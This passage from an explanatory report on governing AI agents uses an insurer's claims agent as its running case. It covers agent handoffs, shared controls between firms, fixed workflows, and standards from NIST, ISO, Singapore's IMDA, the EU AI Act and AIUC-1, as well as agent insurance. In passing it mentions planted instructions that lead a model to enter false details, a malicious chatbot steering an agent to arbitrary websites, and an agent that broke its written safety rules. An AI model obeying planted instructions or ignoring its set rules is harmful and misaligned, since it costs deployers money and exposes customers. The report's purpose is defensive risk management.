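3. The repair firm's agent reports the status of the task. It can mark the task as needing more input, for example if the address is missing.
4. It returns the finished quote.

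The A2A protocol makes agents less likely to misread a handoff, because it standardises the structure of messages and tasks and the way an agent requests missing information. It does not settle whether "quote" means a fixed price or an estimate, or who pays if an agent orders work by mistake. An agent card contains only the publisher's description of the agent. A digital signature can show who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the description is true. A2A therefore works best between organisations that already have a contract.

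### Controls no single firm can apply

The insurer can largely protect itself by treating every email as untrusted, keeping its agents' powers narrow and limiting what any one customer can receive without a handler's involvement. It can also test its agents against imitations of customers' assistants, including dishonest ones. Reid and colleagues consider this locked-down design well suited to claims processing, where the work is simple enough for an agent to manage with few powers.

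Other controls need an agreement between firms. If a fraudster sends one false claim for €450 to each of 50 insurers, no insurer sees anything unusual, but the fraudster collects €22,500. Only a system that combines data from all 50 would reveal the pattern. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, and insurers could try something similar. An agreement could also define common terms, require firms to report incidents to each other and provide a sandbox where they can test their agents together.

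In an open environment, there may be nobody to make such an agreement with. Reid and colleagues identify several controls that would need collective action:

- Identity. Technical standards for agents' credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues them. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free security certificates automatically.
- Withdrawing an identity. Without a central provider, nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly help, but they suit long-running agents poorly.
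- Reputation. A useful system would have to resist invented identities and encourage agents to report bad experiences. No existing system does both.
- Emergency stops. A stock exchange can halt trading on its own market, but no operator can halt a failure that is spreading across many platforms, and one that tried might be liable for the interruption.

An insurer can contribute to standards and share what it learns from incidents, but it should not accept a risk today just because one of these controls might exist later.

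### Using one agent, or none

The simplest way to avoid failures between agents is to use fewer agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* notes that multi-agent systems often bring only minimal gains on popular benchmarks. Those results come from older models. Several agents can still be worthwhile when parts of a job can run at the same time, as in some coding tools. A small insurance claim does not divide that way, because the coverage agent has to wait for the intake agent and the payment agent has to wait for both.

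For many tasks, Reid and colleagues suggest a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software decides the order of the steps and uses a language model only for some of them. For small claims, it could work like this:

1. A model turns the email into a form.
2. Software finds the policy, checks that it is active and compares the amount with the invoice.
3. A model answers one question: does the policy's wording cover this cause of damage?
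4. Software pays the claim or passes it to a handler.

The model that reads the email can only fill in the form, so the workflow keeps the main security benefit of the three agents. No model can start a helper, instruct another model or choose a different tool. A wrong amount on the form will still be wrong in later steps, and a planted instruction can still make the model enter false details. But the insurer can test each step separately and knows which steps will follow.

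A fixed workflow is less flexible than an agent. It cannot investigate a strange leak or work out what to do when the policy lookup fails, so it has to send those claims to a handler or to the original claims agent. The insurer can estimate how many there are by running 1,000 past claims through the workflow. If the workflow settles 900 correctly and passes on the other 100, only about 2,000 of the 20,000 yearly claims would be left for an agent, and the insurer might decide that staff can deal with those.

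## Standards, law and certification

The insurer chose its payment limits, tests and reviews for its own reasons, but it also needs to know which of them a regulator, a business partner or its own liability insurer could demand. As of December 2026, the main instruments written specifically for agents are voluntary. The most important binding instrument, the EU's AI Act, has no separate category for agents.

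### General standards for managing risk

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions:

| Function | What the organisation does | For the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and accountability | Makes the head of home claims its owner |
| Map | Describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect | Lists policyholders, handlers and the systems the agent can reach |
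| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | Runs the test plan and estimates the error rate |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, treats them and responds to incidents | Sets payment limits and practises the shutdown |

The framework is voluntary and offers no certification. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so the insurer cannot use the framework to decide whether wrongly paying 1% of claims is too much. It also covers AI in general, so assessors have to add the risks specific to agents.

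ISO 31000 is broader still, a voluntary guide to managing any kind of risk. ISO does not intend it for certification. An organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses its risks, decides which to treat, and keeps monitoring and recording them. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes missed gains. On that definition, the insurer should weigh both the claims agent's wrong payments and the roughly €130,000 a year it would give up by not using the agent.

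ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which a firm controls its AI. The firm must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, justify any it leaves out, and audit itself. An accredited outside body then checks the system and can certify it. The standard binds only firms that adopt it or promise in a contract to follow it.

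*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (Zeltser, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system rather than an agent's behaviour. An insurer could hold the certificate while its agent wrongly paid 5% of claims, as long as the insurer had assessed and accepted that error rate and kept the records.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for organisations that deploy agents. The government launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, 1.5, came out on 20 May with a small update on 5 June, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law explains that the framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation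 that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Organisations are legally accountable for their agents even if they ignore the framework.

IMDA's recommendations fall into four areas:

| Area | What IMDA recommends | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and limit risks at the start | Choose suitable uses; restrict tools, data and autonomy; give each agent an identity | Keep the €500 limit and block changes to bank details |
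| Make people accountable | Divide responsibilities within the firm and with suppliers; decide when a person must approve | Require the supplier to announce model updates |
| Use technical controls | Test whole workflows, release gradually, monitor, and review changes according to their risk | Run the test plan and the pilot |
| Help users act responsibly | Tell people they are dealing with an agent; train staff and preserve their skills | Say so in every email and name a human contact |

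For the first area, IMDA lists nine factors. The agent's use, the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the agent's actions and whether they can be reversed affect how bad a failure would be. Autonomy, task complexity, system complexity and reliance on an outside supplier affect how likely it is. Access to external systems affects both. ARC's twelve dimensions omit two of these factors, task complexity and the deployer's limited view of a supplier's agent. But IMDA provides no scores or tiers, so two assessors could use the same list and reach different results.

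IMDA's framework is stricter about approvals than the insurer's plan. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions and gives payments and outgoing messages as examples. Taken literally, this would require a handler to approve every claim again. But elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The insurer could also argue that its one-day hold makes small payments reversible. It would be harder to justify letting the agent send emails without approval, because nobody can recall them once sent.

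IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt. The PocketOS agent broke its written safety rules, which is a good reason to share that preference. IMDA also recommends that people not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a handler who may approve claims up to €2,000 could not let an agent pay €5,000.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping its requests. A low rate may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes, so a better test is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. IMDA also says approval requests should be short, make the risk clear and leave out long logs. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that a short request should also state the action's combined consequence.

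For multi-agent systems, IMDA warns of uncontrolled growth in the number of agents, miscoordination, conflicting goals and collusion. It recommends structured messages, limits on shared memory, and testing agents both separately and together. These match the main recommendations in a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, but IMDA cites that report, so its guidance is not independent support for them.

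The framework's case studies show how firms turn such advice into rules. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and staff audit a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for the agent.

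### NIST's planned control overlays

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance, adapted from a standard selection. For example, the catalogue already includes least privilege, and an overlay for agents could spell out what that means for a program that chooses its own tools.

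NIST (2026) set out the planned series in January, in an outline for discussion:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| 8605 | Overview and method |
| 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| 8605D | Using agents, both single-agent and multi-agent |

NIST treats single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate use cases but plans to cover both in the last volume of its series. It intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, release the others through 2026 and 2027, and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

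That timetable seems to have slipped. As of 20 October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline on predictive AI. No draft for agents had appeared. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS that day, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents.

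The outline is written for organisations that already have a security programme and the catalogue's controls for moderate-impact systems. The insurer can start with these. The catalogue also covers least privilege, event logging, attack testing and fail-safe procedures, which all match parts of the insurer's plan. The insurer will have to work out the details for agents itself, such as which messages between the intake and coverage agents to log.

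### The EU AI Act

The AI Act binds companies that provide or deploy AI systems in the EU, with fines for violations. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, it mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting job applications and scoring people for loans. An agent is therefore likely to be high-risk when it screens job applicants but not when it arranges meetings.

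This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because an employee can give a general-purpose agent a new job with one sentence. A company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can also take on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

Deployers of high-risk systems must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
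- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them;
- inform workers before using it in the workplace, and inform people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The private deployers include firms that use AI to price life or health insurance.

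An amendment has postponed these duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain practices |
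| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the amendment; labelling duties for some older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers that follow an official European standard are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk AI was out, and it covers providers' quality management. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a way to organise work such as testing, documentation and change management. A deployer cannot use it to show that its own oversight of an agent is good enough.

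The claims agent would probably not be high-risk, because the Act's list covers insurance systems used for risk assessment and pricing in individuals' life and health insurance, not those that pay claims for damage such as a burst pipe. The insurer could still inadvertently create a high-risk system if it used AI to evaluate handlers by how many planted errors they caught, since that system could fall under the rules on managing workers.

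Other duties already apply. Since August, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If the insurer built the claims agent itself, it has this duty. EU data-protection law also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which is another reason to have a handler confirm each refusal.

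The Act treats the claims agent very differently from ARC, which puts the agent in its highest tier. The Act mainly covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so its requirements would not become stricter if the agent could lose the insurer €900,000.

### US bank guidance

American banks have less guidance on AI agents. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC, whose *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" because they are new and changing quickly.

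A bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults is therefore covered, but an agent that reads the prediction and writes to the borrower is not. The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance sets no enforceable requirements, even for the models it covers. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* points to a footnote under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything left out. The regulators promised to ask for information about banks' use of agents, a request that CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described as planned in July.

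### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for companies that sell agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to combine insurance, audits and certification, and that its backers included a co-founder of Anthropic.

Zeltser describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report each year, while AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter. In February, Schellman (2026) became the first auditor. Sensiba lists four auditors other than itself and Schellman, including BDO and Grant Thornton. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an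 audit of operational controls for the same certificate.

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would have to pay for the losses from a bad certificate. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears, and AIUC collects its fees long before most claims arrive.

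In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, AIUC recommends that institutions obtain a documented assurance conclusion for each important use of AI. This is sensible advice, since an agent's risk depends on how it is deployed, but if regulators adopted it, demand for assurance would grow and AIUC would profit.

Another weakness is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to certify and with which tools. If the insurer bought a certified claims agent, it should check that the audit covered the same model version, connected to a payment system, and ask for the latest quarterly results. Even those can be out of date for a product that changes quickly. At the rate Westcott counted, Codex would have had about 250 releases between two quarterly tests.

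A certificate does not replace legal duties. AgentCertified notes that AIUC-1 leaves out duties the AI Act places on deployers, including assessing fundamental rights impacts.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Ordinary business insurance is a poor fit for agents. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warned in July that conventional policies were not designed for them and that disputes might already be forming. Suppose a mass attack makes the claims agent pay €900,000. The insurer's cyber policy might not apply because nobody broke in, and a fraud policy might not apply because the agent that was tricked is not an employee. Both policies could leave such a case unaddressed, and the insurer would find out only after the loss.

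Insurance policies that once did not mention AI increasingly exclude it. In the US, many insurers use standard wording written by the Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the standards body ISO), and its AI exclusions were spreading by November. That month, Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reported on a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms that addresses losses standard cyber and general liability policies do not cover. A month earlier, Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) described Harbor, another new company in this market. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs had obtained the first policy backed by AIUC-1 in February, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*.

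Demand may grow with litigation. American Banker cites a Gallagher Re and MIT report, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage exaggerates the growth because few people used generative AI in 2021.

Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m* that "the premium becomes the audit", because an underwriter has to price the risk. A premium does imply an estimate of the risk. For example, an underwriter that charges €20,000 a year to cover one loss of €1 million and expects to break even must believe that such a loss happens less than once in 50 years. But underwriters have almost no loss history for agents, so early premiums will partly reflect guesses and competition for customers.

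For the claims agent, such a policy may not be worth much against mass fraud, because with the insurer's controls in place, the expected cost of an attack is about €10,000 a year, which the insurer could bear itself. Cover would be more useful for losses that payment limits do not cap, such as the cost of lawsuits if the agent leaks customers' bank details.

### Whether voluntary standards improve practice

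Supporters can cite a trial, described in IMDA's framework, in which Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer. An agent helping people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to visit arbitrary websites. A deployer that followed IMDA's advice to test whole workflows would have a good chance of finding such problems before its customers did. A shared list of controls also helps small firms that have no agent specialist and might never think to test a shutdown.

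These examples do not show that the framework caused the good practice. IMDA collected them from companies and agencies willing to describe their work, and such organisations were probably already more careful than most. The examples cover savings and design choices but include few error rates.

The evidence for the opposing view is more specific, though also incomplete. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls. Sellers choose and pay their auditors, and he writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC 2, an older certificate for service companies. APRA's review found a similar gap between documents and practice at large financial firms.

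Anyone who relies on security and compliance questionnaires can no longer treat a completed one as evidence that somebody spent time on the subject, as one of IMDA's own case studies shows. Cyber Sierra built an agent that answers these questions from the company's past answers and policy documents. At a Hong Kong financial institution, it cut the work from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The answers may well be accurate, since the system checks them against evidence.

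A certificate deserves more weight when it is based on attacks against the product the deployer will use than when it is based on policies. AIUC-1's technical tests are therefore more informative about a purchased claims agent than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, despite AIUC's conflicts of interest. The ISO certificate is better evidence that someone at the supplier will respond when the agent fails.

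Nobody has yet published a comparison of losses from certified and uncertified agents. Companies that insure both kinds could produce one within a few years if they record what each agent is allowed to do as well as whether it is certified. Otherwise, a certified agent that only answers questions would look safer than an uncertified one that makes payments, even if certification did nothing to reduce losses.
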